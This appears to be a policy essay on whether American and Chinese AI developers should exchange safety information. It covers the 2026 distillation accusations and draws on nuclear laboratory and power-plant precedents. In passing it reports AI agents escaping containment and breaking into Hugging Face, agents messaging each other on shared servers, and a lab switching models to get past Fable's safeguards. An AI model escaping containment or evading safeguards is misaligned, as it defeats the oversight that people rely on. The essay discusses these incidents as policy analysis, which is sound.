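The US government had been moving towards a formal accusation for months. In April, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, described "industrial-scale" distillation in a memo. He warned that it could strip the guardrails from the copied models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

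On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory saying that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok for distillation since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies said that Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it.

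The agencies said that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. This only loosely matches Anthropic's report. Anthropic said that Moonshot's traffic went overwhelmingly to the Opus models, and it counted just one distillation case, apparently Zhipu's, involving Fable or the stronger Mythos models. The agencies may have had other evidence, but outsiders cannot compare the two accounts properly.

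One of the agencies' recommendations could interfere with safety testing. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that they advised American companies to subtly alter answers when they suspect distillation, to make the answers less useful for training. A Chinese laboratory that ran thousands of test questions through an API might receive altered answers and unknowingly publish a wrong score. Two companies that want to test each other's models would need to agree on named accounts that will receive unaltered answers.

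DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Zhipu appear on both the agencies' list and Anthropic's. ByteDance and Tencent, the other two leading Chinese developers, appear on neither. An American company might find it easier to begin talks with one of these two, though their absence from the lists doesn't prove that they never distilled an American model.

Zhipu is the most awkward case because it has also done more than most Chinese developers to engage with foreign safety work. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking skills shortly before releasing GLM-5.3. Zhipu gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, which its staff thought had weaker safeguards. Zhipu also held back GLM-5.3's weights while security partners tested the model for misuse. Both accounts may be true, since a company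 can copy a dangerous skill to keep up with its rivals and still worry about what its customers will do with it.

### China's answer

China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) translates the statement in full. The ministry called the accusations baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use "for models to learn from each other". It said distillation spreads the benefits of AI to developing countries, and that American companies' own reports show they distil Chinese models extensively.

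The ministry also objected to American user agreements with "broad geographical restrictions and other unfair terms". It did not name Anthropic, but the description fits the ban well. It said US security agencies were using state power to enforce a few companies' unfair terms and protect an American monopoly on computing power. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, but said China still wanted the official AI dialogue. Four of the accused companies did not immediately answer questions, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

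The ministry is right that the technique is neutral, and American developers don't dispute this. They object to false identities, stolen cards and broken contracts, which the ministry's answer does not address. The comparison with American distillation of Chinese models is also weak where the Chinese company has published the weights and allowed others to build on them.

The charge of double standards is stronger when it concerns training data. CyberScoop points out that American AI companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organisations who say their work was used to train models without permission. A developer that defends its own use of other people's writing will find it hard to persuade Chinese critics that training on its model's output is theft. Fortune (2026) treated the boundary between theft and standard industry practice as an open question when Anthropic made its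 first accusations.

Developers can exchange warnings about incidents without settling this question, but they need to settle it, at least in a contract, before one gives the other API access.

### The case against an exchange

Opponents can point to the narrow gap between the two countries' models. If Chinese developers are about seven months behind, advice that saves them a month removes a seventh of the American lead. Opponents do not want to waste that lead, which took a lot of money to build. Just Security attributes it partly to computing power, citing an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that put the American share of the world's high-end AI capacity at 74% and China's at 14%.

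The premise is sound, but a narrow gap is also a reason to talk. A company whose models will probably have today's dangerous skills within a year will need good safeguards by then. If Chinese developers were ten years behind, American engineers would have little reason to tell them about escaping agents. An exchange of scores on 40 old questions also reveals very little compared with 151 million answers from Claude. A company that wants to protect its lead would gain much more from closing fraudulent accounts than from avoiding a meeting about incidents.

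Opponents also argue that sharing safety knowledge means sharing capability knowledge, and the distillation dispute gives them good evidence. A hard test that can be graded automatically can also be used for training with little change. Before its campaign, Zhipu used public data on software flaws to build hacking challenges, then collected an American model's solutions. A safety tester would build much the same challenges to measure how dangerous a model is. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, as many evaluators do, and could use the grades as rewards in training.

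Sheehan accepts that testing for a capability can be close to building it, and suggests that talks move to general approaches when the details are too risky. This is a good but partial answer. Advice on containment also gives away almost no capability. The risk of sharing capabilities therefore rules out some subjects, especially new hacking and biology tests, but leaves plenty to discuss.

Anthropic's own account of distillation further weakens the premise. The company says a distilled model can gain dangerous skills even from exchanges that contain little about biology or hacking, but does not inherit Claude's safeguards. If so, some Chinese developers are already getting American capabilities without the accompanying safeguards. Refusing to discuss safeguards does not stop them from getting those capabilities, and it makes the lack of protection worse.

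A third objection is that the Chinese state can obtain whatever Chinese companies learn. Anthropic says some of the laboratories are subject to the Communist Party's control, and the US agencies said the distillation took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". Given China's laws on state secrets and software flaws, an American engineer should assume that anything she tells Alibaba may reach a ministry, and possibly the army.

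On that assumption, she can still share techniques that would do no harm in a military laboratory, and should withhold those that would. The Chinese military can also use Chinese models without giving anyone a secret order. The surveillance user in Anthropic's report appears to have been an ordinary customer, and anyone can download an open-weight model. Secret access by the state is a strong reason to withhold undisclosed flaws but a weak reason to withhold advice on sealing off a test.

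The last objection is that talks give companies credit without changing what they do. The poor record of the Seoul commitments, in China and elsewhere, supports this objection. The distillation campaigns seem to have grown after Anthropic exposed them in February, and they continued through the summer while the two governments prepared their dialogue. A Chinese developer could send a delegation to a safety workshop while another department opens fake accounts. An American developer could use the workshop to look responsible while it ignores warnings from its own security staff.

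This is the most convincing objection to public declarations, since signing one takes little effort and brings good publicity. It applies less to a private exchange between engineers, which does little for anyone's reputation. The other companies can also stop inviting one that can report no change in its conduct after a year of meetings.

### The case in favour

Supporters of dialogue first point to harms that cross borders. Anthropic's September report describes a China-based company that used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personalities on dating apps aimed at Americans, which talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks. The company used several developers' models for different parts of the scheme, so no developer could see all of it. Anthropic shared what it found with other AI laboratories, but the report does not say that any were Chinese.

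The same report shows how easily a determined user can move between models. Some researchers who wanted help with sensitive biology turned to other models when Claude refused. Better safeguards at one company may therefore just send the worst customers to another, unless that company has been warned. Police and security services are responsible for dealing with criminals, but they often learn of an online scheme late, while a developer can close an account within minutes.

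Supporters also argue that each side sees failures the other misses. Anthropic says AI providers can see threats in real use that even governments cannot. Its staff learned about Chinese surveillance work from requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek had forwarded. Moonshot's staff presumably see much that Anthropic never will, such as how people misuse a model in Chinese or what goes wrong when customers alter published weights.

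Companies are most reluctant to share their most useful failures, as OpenAI was with its early warnings about escaping agents. Supporters of dialogue can fairly say that there is a lot to learn, but they can't assume that companies would disclose it just because they met.

A further argument is that one careless developer can harm everyone. Some simple arithmetic shows how this works. Imagine 13 frontier developers, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, and assume that the chances are independent. The probability of at least one disaster in a year is

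1 − 0.99¹³ ≈ 12%.

If the six international developers cut their own risk to 0.1% and the seven Chinese developers change nothing, the probability falls only to about 7%:

1 − 0.999⁶ × 0.99⁷ ≈ 7%.

If all 13 companies reach 0.1%, the combined risk falls to about 1.3%. The 1% figure is invented, but the pattern holds for any small risk. Once a company has made itself safe, most of the remaining danger comes from others, so helping them becomes one of the best ways for it to protect itself.

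The most careless developer is also the least likely to attend a safety meeting or act on what it hears, so an exchange might make the careful companies more careful and leave the dangerous one unchanged. The careless company need not be Chinese, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI.

Finally, supporters say that talking can improve safety without any bargain. Chinese researchers already use British testing software and cite American risk policies without being offered anything in return. But if published work spreads this well, companies could publish more and skip the meetings. For general methods, publishing is probably better, since it takes little effort, reaches everyone and avoids most export problems. Meetings are worth the trouble for discussing what companies won't publish, such as a near miss that would embarrass them, and questions that a published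 paper leaves open.

The arguments for talking support a fairly narrow exchange, and most of the objections don't apply to it. Both sides could accept warnings about incidents, advice on containment and scores on old tests. Sharing new dangerous-capability tests and allowing routine API access are much harder to defend while the distillation campaigns continue.

### The fear of containment

Chinese critics raise a different objection, that Americans use safety talk to hold China back. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China says that China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem. When Dario Amodei called in September for American laboratories to slow down, China Daily described the proposal as a "self-serving bid for profit". China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay that discussed some of the gravest risks from AI and hinted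 that American laboratories were hypocrites.

Critics can find evidence for their suspicion in Anthropic's February post on distillation, where the company wrote that it had consistently supported export controls "to help maintain America’s lead in AI". It argued that Chinese progress depended in significant part on capabilities taken from American models, and that distillation on this scale needs advanced chips, which strengthened the case for chip controls. A reader in Beijing could reasonably wonder whether Anthropic's warnings about the dangers of AI serve its commercial interests, since the company also refuses Chinese customers, wants China to have fewer chips and sells one of the world's strongest models.

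A joint slowdown would also affect the two sides differently. If the Americans are seven months ahead and everyone stops for a year, the Americans will still be seven months ahead when work resumes, and the Chinese companies will have lost a year in which they might have caught up. Amodei's appeal does not fit this reading perfectly, because he addressed American laboratories, and a slowdown by them alone would let China close the gap. According to Schaefer, the Trump administration rejected the idea for that reason.

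Events in November gave the critics more material. On 15 November the United States and nine other members of Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on AI supply chains, signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The other signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. On the same day, the Commerce Department issued its rule to stop Chinese companies using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen four days later.

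Without naming China, the signatories promised to protect critical infrastructure and sensitive technologies from theft and from "undue access, influence, or control". When the group began, the State Department said it did not mean to isolate any one country, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Few in Beijing seem to have believed this. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said countries should not draw ideological lines or form "exclusive groupings" in AI. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese science ministry's newspaper, accused the ten countries of building "an exclusive small circle" in the name of security.

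Zhang Mengran gave the fuller argument in the same newspaper's Chinese edition. Zhang argues that advanced AI systems draw on programmers, factories and markets in many countries, so cutting China out would raise costs and slow everyone down. Zhang also says that export controls have helped Chinese chip makers grow at the expense of the American company Nvidia, and that a few countries should not decide who takes part in governing AI, because it concerns all of humanity. The article cites a Spanish research institute, Elcano, which called the first Pax Silica declaration a non-binding political signal. That slightly weakens the charge of containment, since the declaration does not commit anyone to containing China.

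Two parts of the declaration could affect contact between developers. The text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), counts "knowledge" among the sensitive technologies the signatories want to protect. They have not said whether this includes knowledge about testing models or building safeguards, and a cautious official could assume it does. They also plan a working group on AI security and resilience, which China will presumably not attend. Singapore, where Chinese and Western experts have often met, is among the signatories. It may still be an acceptable place to meet, but Chinese companies now have a reason to question whether it is.

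More restrictions may follow. Maxwell notes that the Trump administration was considering disclosure rules for American companies that use Chinese models. The administration might have good security reasons for these rules, such as the risk of a hidden backdoor, but Zhipu's managers would probably see them as another attempt to drive away their customers.

The critics are right that the United States wants to slow China's AI industry. American officials hardly hide it, and the chip controls have no other plausible aim. But that doesn't mean all American safety advice serves the same purpose. Chinese engineers can check by asking whether the advice would still help them if their company never slowed down or gave up anything. Advice to look for messages between agents on a shared server easily passes this test, but a request to stop publishing weights or to train smaller models fails it, and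 Chinese developers are entitled to ask who gains from such a request.

American developers who want to be believed should therefore keep such requests out of technical meetings. They could also admit that their companies support chip controls, since their Chinese counterparts already know this and trying to hide it would make everything else they say sound less honest.

### Safety in parallel

Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, proposes a middle course that he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks from its own AI systems out of self-interest, whatever the other does. The most important decisions would be domestic, and binding agreements would be a welcome extra. Contact would still help each side learn about new threats, ways of dealing with them, and what the other does about safety.

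The second benefit matters because ignorance can speed up a race. If American leaders know nothing about Chinese testing, they will tend to assume that China has sacrificed safety for speed, and feel pressure to do the same. Chinese leaders may reason the same way. Sheehan hopes that contact will give each side confidence that the other understands the technology and its risks.

He also thinks Americans can learn from China, which over four years has built a system of compulsory registration and testing for AI models without, in his view, dramatically slowing innovation. He does not want the United States to copy the system, because much of it conflicts with free speech and gives the state too much power over companies. But American officials could study how the registration and testing work, as Chinese experts already study American policy.

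Sheehan describes talks between governments and between scholars, but the idea may suit developers better because it requires only changes that a company can make by itself. If OpenAI told Alibaba how OpenAI's agents had escaped, and Alibaba fixed the same weakness, both would be safer even if Alibaba shared nothing in return. OpenAI would benefit because Alibaba's agents would be less likely to attack it or anyone else.

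The weakness of the approach is that one-sided help may not last. Staff who send warnings for a year and receive none will struggle to explain to their managers why they should continue. Chinese scholars have also insisted on reciprocity, and the Commerce Ministry wants talks based on "equality, mutual benefit, and win-win cooperation". Developers could address this concern without a formal trade by agreeing to each bring one of their own problems to every meeting. Sheehan concedes that the approach may not be enough as the technology advances. It also does nothing to restrain a company that understands a danger and goes ahead anyway.

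His firmest view is that China should not offer to do more on safety in return for looser American export controls on chips. If Chinese officials want only looser controls, he thinks the United States should walk away. He argues that safety requires constant work on problems that keep changing, and that people who do this work only as a concession to another country will do it badly.

The opposing argument is also reasonable. Governments often trade different kinds of concessions, and Beijing might take a risk more seriously if it gained something by doing so. Sheehan's reason is also weaker for steps outsiders can observe. If a Chinese company agreed to delay publishing a model's weights for three months, anyone could check whether it had, regardless of its motives.

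A trade of chips for safety would still be a bad deal for both sides. The United States could not easily take chips back once it had delivered them, while a Chinese company could quietly cut its safety team the following year. In China, the offer would confirm the suspicion that Americans use safety as leverage, and officials might hold back useful precautions to trade them later. Developers could not make the trade anyway, since only the US government can license the chips. A company that wants to discuss incidents with a foreign rival can leave chips off the agenda, as it would prices and launch dates.

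## Precedents in nuclear weapons laboratories and power plants

Nuclear scientists have held technical talks with foreign rivals in conditions in some ways worse than those AI developers face, since some of them designed the bombs their countries aimed at each other. In the 1960s the United States let the Soviet Union learn about a lock that prevents the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Since 1989, power plant operators from both sides of the Cold War have inspected one another's reactors. In the 1990s American weapons laboratories worked with Chinese and Russian ones on protecting nuclear material from theft.

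| Case | Who talked | What they shared | What they kept back | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China laboratories | Weapons designers and a civilian institute | Ways to guard and count nuclear material | Weapon designs, data on past tests | 1994 to 1999 |
| US–Russia laboratories | Weapons designers | The same, plus basic science and some warhead safety | Weapon designs | 1992 to the mid-2010s |
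| World Association of Nuclear Operators | Companies and state bodies that run power plants | Plant reviews, reports of events | Review results, from the public | Since 1989 |
| Locks on weapons | American officials, to the Soviet Union | The idea and its purpose | Circuits and codes | A few disclosures in the 1960s |

### American and Chinese weapons laboratories

The exchange between American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories is the closest precedent, both by country and by type of institution. The American laboratories were Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, and their main partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons and has its main site in Mianyang, in the south-west. The China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian body near Beijing, also took part. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*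 (Hecker, 2026) is the fullest first-hand account. Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997.

Personal contact began long before any programme. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, visited Los Alamos with a Chinese delegation in 1978 and arranged visits in both directions for the next sixteen years. Few people knew about his ties to the weapons programme. In 1990 five Americans visited the Lop Nur nuclear test site at his invitation. Two were weapons scientists and three were connected with American intelligence. According to Hecker, the Chinese knew who the real weapons scientists were. Before Hecker's second trip in 1994, Yang advised him to come either as a scientist and deal directly with the academy, or as an official and go through the military, with "no mixing".

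That July the State Department authorised a formal programme. In *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998), Prindle, who managed Sandia's China work, calls it unofficial because no government officials took part in the exchanges. But officials from six US government bodies supervised the American scientists. Hecker had wanted to start with basic science, which he considers the best way to build trust. The State Department limited the work to arms control and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and Hecker thinks Los Alamos lost its close ties with the Chinese weapons designers as a result.

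The main project concerned guarding and counting nuclear material. The counting works much like a shop's stocktaking. Suppose a store starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg, ships out 30 kg and then measures 89.4 kg on its shelves. The missing amount is

100 + 20 − 30 − 89.4 = 0.6 kg.

Whether anyone should worry depends on the instruments. If each of the four measurements has a standard error of 0.5%, the combined error is

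√(0.5² + 0.1² + 0.15² + 0.447²) ≈ 0.69 kg,

so the missing 0.6 kg may be no more than measurement error. With instruments accurate to 0.1%, the combined error falls to about 0.14 kg, and the manager should suspect theft or a serious mistake.

In the summer of 1998 the laboratories spent a week showing Chinese officials and nuclear managers how such a system works. The demonstration took place at the civilian institute, in a vault-type room that held real nuclear material. The Chinese side supplied the room, the material and the measuring instruments, while the Americans supplied security sensors, a computer to control entry and alarms, and accounting software. Prindle stresses that the United States sent China no money and that both sides had to contribute.

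None of this helps anyone design a better warhead, so it was a good subject for rivals to discuss. Advice on how to contain AI agents is similar in that respect.

Other work was closer to policy. In August 1997, American scientists explained to Chinese weapons designers how they advise the US government on which nuclear technology to control. Eighteen people travelled 28 hours from Mianyang to attend. One academy representative concluded that China's designers should play the same role, because "the government has to listen to us". China issued new export rules for nuclear technology the same week. The meeting is very unlikely to have prompted them in so few days, but it gave the designers a better idea of how to advise on enforcing them.

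The Foreign Service Journal (2026) notes that China set up its export controls in the 1990s under American pressure and with American technical help, and now uses them to threaten the United States with restrictions on rare earths.

The Chinese side refused some proposals. In 1996 the Americans suggested jointly analysing ground tremors from mining in both countries, so that monitors could tell a mine blast from a secret nuclear test. The weapons academy said this was outside its work. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests also declined, because it feared the recordings would help outsiders work out how powerful past tests had been.

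Its fear was reasonable. Seismologists estimate an explosion's power, or yield Y, from the magnitude m of its tremors:

m = a + b log₁₀ Y.

The constant b is roughly 0.75, but a depends on the local rock. If an analyst's value for a is wrong by 0.3, the estimated yield is wrong by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. Better knowledge of the rock therefore improves the yield estimate for every past test. When Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director, visited Lop Nur in the early 1980s, he took rock home for the laboratory to analyse. *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*, published by the American Foreign Service Association, says that what visitors learned about the geology and the depth of the tunnels allowed more precise estimates of China's yields. An AI developer should expect rivals to study harmless-looking technical details in the same way.

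Each side also withheld information from the other. While Hecker and four colleagues were visiting Mianyang in October 1994, their hosts' organisation carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur without telling them. Earlier that year, the US Energy Department had refused to let Chinese visitors see the Nevada test site, although the Chinese had already opened Lop Nur to Americans.

### The Cox Report and the case of Wen Ho Lee

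In 1995 an informant gave the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, an advanced American submarine warhead. Investigators suspected a leak from the weapons laboratories. A committee of the House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, began investigating satellite companies in 1998 and took up the suspected leak that October. Its classified report of January 1999 concluded that China had stolen designs for the most advanced American warheads.

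On 6 March the New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors later charged him with moving large amounts of restricted information to an easily accessible computer, but not with giving it to China. He spent months in solitary confinement and pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling information, and the judge apologized to him. Hecker has little sympathy for Lee and calls his security breaches egregious, but says nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

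A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah took a more careful view in April 1999, finding that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also wanted the government to weigh the possible benefits of contacts between laboratories before ending those contacts.

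The joint projects can't have been the source of the W88 information, since the informant came forward in 1995 and the workshops began in 1996. Earlier visits might in principle have leaked something. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a Livermore paper from September 1999, rejects the committee's suggestion that the scientists had met without controls, and says elaborate controls existed from the beginning. Even if these controls existed and protected the secrets, they did not protect the programme. Few people in Congress seem to have known about or trusted them.

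The Chinese government cut off all contact with the American laboratories, and officials in Washington also strongly discouraged contact. The formal programme had lasted about five years, and its joint projects only two years.

Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons agency, and General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's weapons research, both wanted to restart US-Chinese cooperation and came close. Brooks wrote to Qian in late 2003. Qian replied through a colleague that the letter had to state that the past cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Brooks could get officials to agree that it had been legal but not that it had been beneficial, and he eventually told Hecker that the Chinese should just get over it.

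Qian had personal reasons for insisting. Chinese newspapers and broadcasters had repeated the American accusations, and many people in China believed that their famous bomb designers had succeeded by copying. Chinese scientists told Hecker that even their friends and families seemed to believe it. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) found that the subject was still sensitive fifteen years after the report.

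### What the exchange achieved

Civilian work recovered. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories and Chinese agencies improved security at 11 facilities that held large amounts of radioactive material, and removed thousands of radiation sources from 13 sites. In 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security training centre near Beijing. Official cooperation has since stalled, but NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, reports that it met Chinese experts at the centre in July 2026 for a Track 2 dialogue.

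Hecker believes that the whole effort greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites. He has visited China about 40 times and saw lax or missing precautions in 1994, so his view deserves weight. But he helped create the programme, and in the same account he admits that nobody is sure how much the weapons sites adopted after 1999. The benefits at civilian sites are much better documented.

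His account also gives opponents of such exchanges some evidence. He thinks the Chinese visitors cared less about particular secrets than about how American laboratories recruited scientists, divided up research and checked computer models against experiments. Since then the academy has rebuilt itself largely on the American pattern, with its own graduate school and modern research facilities. It learned much of this from open publications and from Chinese scientists who had studied in the United States, so the exchange probably played only a small part. But an AI company could remove every secret from its slides and still teach a visitor how a well-run laboratory organises its work.

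China still had foreign partners after the break with the United States. Its weapons designers had been working with Russian designers since the early 1990s, on science relevant to weapons rather than on guarding nuclear material, and a letter from the head of the Chinese academy shows that they were still doing so in 2020. The United States had mainly offered help with security, the help it most wanted China to have, and it lost most of its insight into the laboratories when the contact ended.

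### American and Russian weapons laboratories

The Russian exchange grew out of the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991. Weapons scientists were going unpaid, the country could barely guard its nuclear material, and American officials feared that some of the scientists would sell their knowledge to Iran or Iraq. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Renewing ties among American and Russian nuclear scientists* describes a meeting that December at which Hecker suggested to the US Energy Secretary, James Watkins, that they ask the Russian directors what it would take to keep their people at home.

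The directors of both Russian design laboratories visited Livermore on 10 and 11 February 1992 and Los Alamos over the next three days, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*. The American directors travelled to Russia two weeks later. Hecker (2017) recalls that Yuli Khariton, the scientific leader of the Soviet bomb programme, met their plane at Sarov, a secret city closed to outsiders for decades.

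The US Energy and State departments moved quickly, issuing guidelines for laboratory cooperation in March. *National laboratory technical exchanges with institutions and laboratories* describes this cooperation as a way to give weapons scientists meaningful work outside weapons, so that they would not emigrate to countries that wanted a bomb. China's programme took two more years to get a letter of approval and was much smaller.

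Work on guarding nuclear material soon followed. *China's Fissile Material Protection, Control, and Accounting* (2002) distinguishes two American programmes. One helped Russia secure its warheads and the material from dismantled ones, and the other improved protection and accounting at civilian and military sites. Over about two decades the United States spent billions of dollars on fences, sensors, vaults and accounting systems at dozens of sites. American and Russian scientists also did basic research together and discussed how to keep warheads safe in storage and transport, but neither side shared its weapon designs. In *Doomed to Cooperate* (2023), a history told by the participants, a Russian scientist who used to vet projects recalls that warhead safety was important and "not too sensitive" for cooperation.

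Hecker's *Epilogue* (2023) to that history reports that there was no serious nuclear accident, no weapon was stolen or sold, little material was lost and only limited knowledge leaked. Some of the credit belongs to the Russian guards and scientists who stayed at their posts, often without pay, and to the recovery of the Russian economy after 2000. Nobody can know what would have happened without the American money. But the new locks and detectors were real and visible, which makes them a much firmer result than most dialogues produce.

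The cooperation declined as Russia grew richer and relations worsened. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States suspended much of its nuclear cooperation, and late that year Russia told the United States that it would end most of the joint work on securing nuclear material in Russia. In 2016 Russia also suspended an agreement on nuclear research. By then the exchange had continued for more than twenty years despite disputes over wars, missiles and NATO expansion.

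The American exchange with Russian laboratories lasted longer than the one with Chinese laboratories, and a difference Hecker points to may partly explain why. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, so their scientists met as equals. China had carried out about 45, so American politicians could more easily believe that Chinese visitors had come only to learn. Russia also clearly needed help, and the danger was frightening enough to win votes in Congress. American and Chinese AI developers are closer in skill than American and Chinese bomb designers were in 1994, but they have no comparable emergency to make them cooperate.

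### Power plant operators after Chernobyl

Two of the worst accidents in nuclear power followed warnings that reached too few people. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling by mistake, but they recovered in time. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted. In 1983 engineers at Ignalina in Soviet Lithuania found that, in some conditions, inserting their reactor's control rods briefly increased its power instead of reducing it. Chernobyl had reactors of the same type, but its operating instructions did not explain the danger. The effect contributed to the explosion there in 1986.

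American utilities responded to the Three Mile Island accident by setting up an institute to inspect one another's plants. After Chernobyl, operators elsewhere decided they needed a similar body that worked across borders, and they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989. It has offices in several cities, including Moscow, Atlanta, Paris and Tokyo. Nearly every commercial reactor operator is a member, including those in the United States, Russia and China.

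In a WANO peer review, a team of engineers from other plants, usually from several countries, visits a plant for two or three weeks. They watch people at work, ask questions and compare what they see with an agreed description of good practice. Then they tell the plant's managers what needs to improve, and some of them return later to check. Because the reviewers run reactors themselves, they are hard to mislead about daily routine, and they often take good ideas back to their own plants.

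Members also send WANO reports of equipment failures and mistakes. Its staff look for patterns and turn the most important ones into recommendations to all members. Review teams then check whether each plant has acted on them. These checks address the failure at Chernobyl, where somebody had noticed the danger but the warning changed too little. A channel for AI incidents would need similar checks, because a developer in Beijing might otherwise file a warning about agents sharing a server and do nothing.

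WANO keeps its review reports confidential and normally gives them only to the operator concerned. Managers would probably hide more from reviewers whose notes might reach a newspaper, a regulator or a court. But confidentiality also prevents people who live near a plant from finding out whether its managers have ignored a serious criticism, and outsiders from measuring how much good the reviews do.

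Visits by fellow operators did not uncover years of falsified safety records at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), a Japanese member of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). An inspector who had worked for a contractor exposed the falsification by writing to the Japanese authorities, and TEPCO admitted it in 2002. In 2011 a tsunami flooded TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant, cut off its power and led to meltdowns in three reactors.

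WANO's reviews had concentrated on how people ran a plant and paid less attention to whether its design could survive a large flood. Critics argued that operators had been too polite to one another and that secrecy had allowed this. WANO's members then agreed to more frequent reviews and expanded them to cover emergency planning, severe accidents and the storage of used fuel, but kept the reports confidential.

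The criticism is fair. WANO could address it by publishing the date of each review and whether the operator had dealt with the most serious findings, without describing those findings. An association of AI developers could do the same from the start. This would give outsiders some reason for trust and embarrass a company that had skipped its reviews or ignored the results.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

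In the early 1960s the United States had nuclear weapons in several European countries, and in some places an allied soldier or a rebellious officer might have been able to seize one. American engineers therefore developed the permissive action link, a lock inside the weapon that keeps part of its firing system disconnected until someone enters the right code. Later versions disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts. If the code has six digits and the lock allows ten guesses, a thief who guesses at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of unlocking the weapon.

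In 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe to prevent unauthorized use. American officials then had to decide whether to tell the Soviet Union about the locks. The United States would be safer if Soviet weapons had them too, because a Soviet officer would be less able to fire a missile without orders. But details of the mechanism might help someone defeat it, and a government with better control over its weapons might feel free to deploy them more widely.

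Officials decided to share the idea of the locks but keep the circuits and codes secret. They described the locks and their purpose in public, knowing that Soviet officials would take notice. This was more a disclosure than a dialogue, and it required no treaty, joint committee or Soviet promise in return. It also required no terms for ending it, because the idea could not be taken back once the Soviets had it.

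Soviet engineers developed their own locks and codes, but the Soviet leadership had always been anxious to keep control of its officers and might have had them do so without the disclosure. The disclosure did little harm and may have helped, though a stronger claim is probably not justified.

When Agnew visited Lop Nur, Chinese specialists asked him for help with the locks, and he passed the request on to Washington. The basic idea was already public by then, so they presumably wanted to know how to build the locks. The Energy Department refused, citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a decision Agnew considered very short-sighted.

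The Non-Proliferation Treaty seems a weak legal reason for refusing to share the locks with China. It forbids a nuclear power to give nuclear weapons to anyone or to help a country without them make them. But it counts any country that tested one before 1967 as a nuclear power, and China first tested one in 1964. American secrecy law was probably a bigger obstacle. In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues told the Energy Department that China might meanwhile have got help with the locks from Russia. If so, the refusal delayed a safeguard that was in America's interest and gave Russia the chance to supply it.

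Publicly describing a safeguard works well when a capable engineer can reinvent it once she knows it is possible. Many AI safeguards are like this, such as having a second classifier check what the first one flags. Public description works less well when the details are the hard part, as they seem to have been for the Chinese.

### Where the comparison with AI developers fails

Los Alamos and the Chinese academy had no customers to lose, and because they belonged to their governments, one decision in each capital could start or stop an exchange. Private companies had a harder time in the same period. After Chinese rockets carrying American satellites failed in the 1990s, engineers from the satellite makers Loral and Hughes helped China investigate the causes because they wanted their next satellites to reach orbit. But what engineers learn from making satellite rockets reliable can also help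 them build reliable missiles, and the US government accused both companies of breaking export rules. Loral paid $14 million and Hughes paid $32 million, Hecker reports.

An American AI company that helped a Chinese one find out why its agents had escaped would be in much the same position as Loral. The American engineers would have good commercial and safety reasons to help, but a prosecutor might consider only that they had improved the Chinese product.

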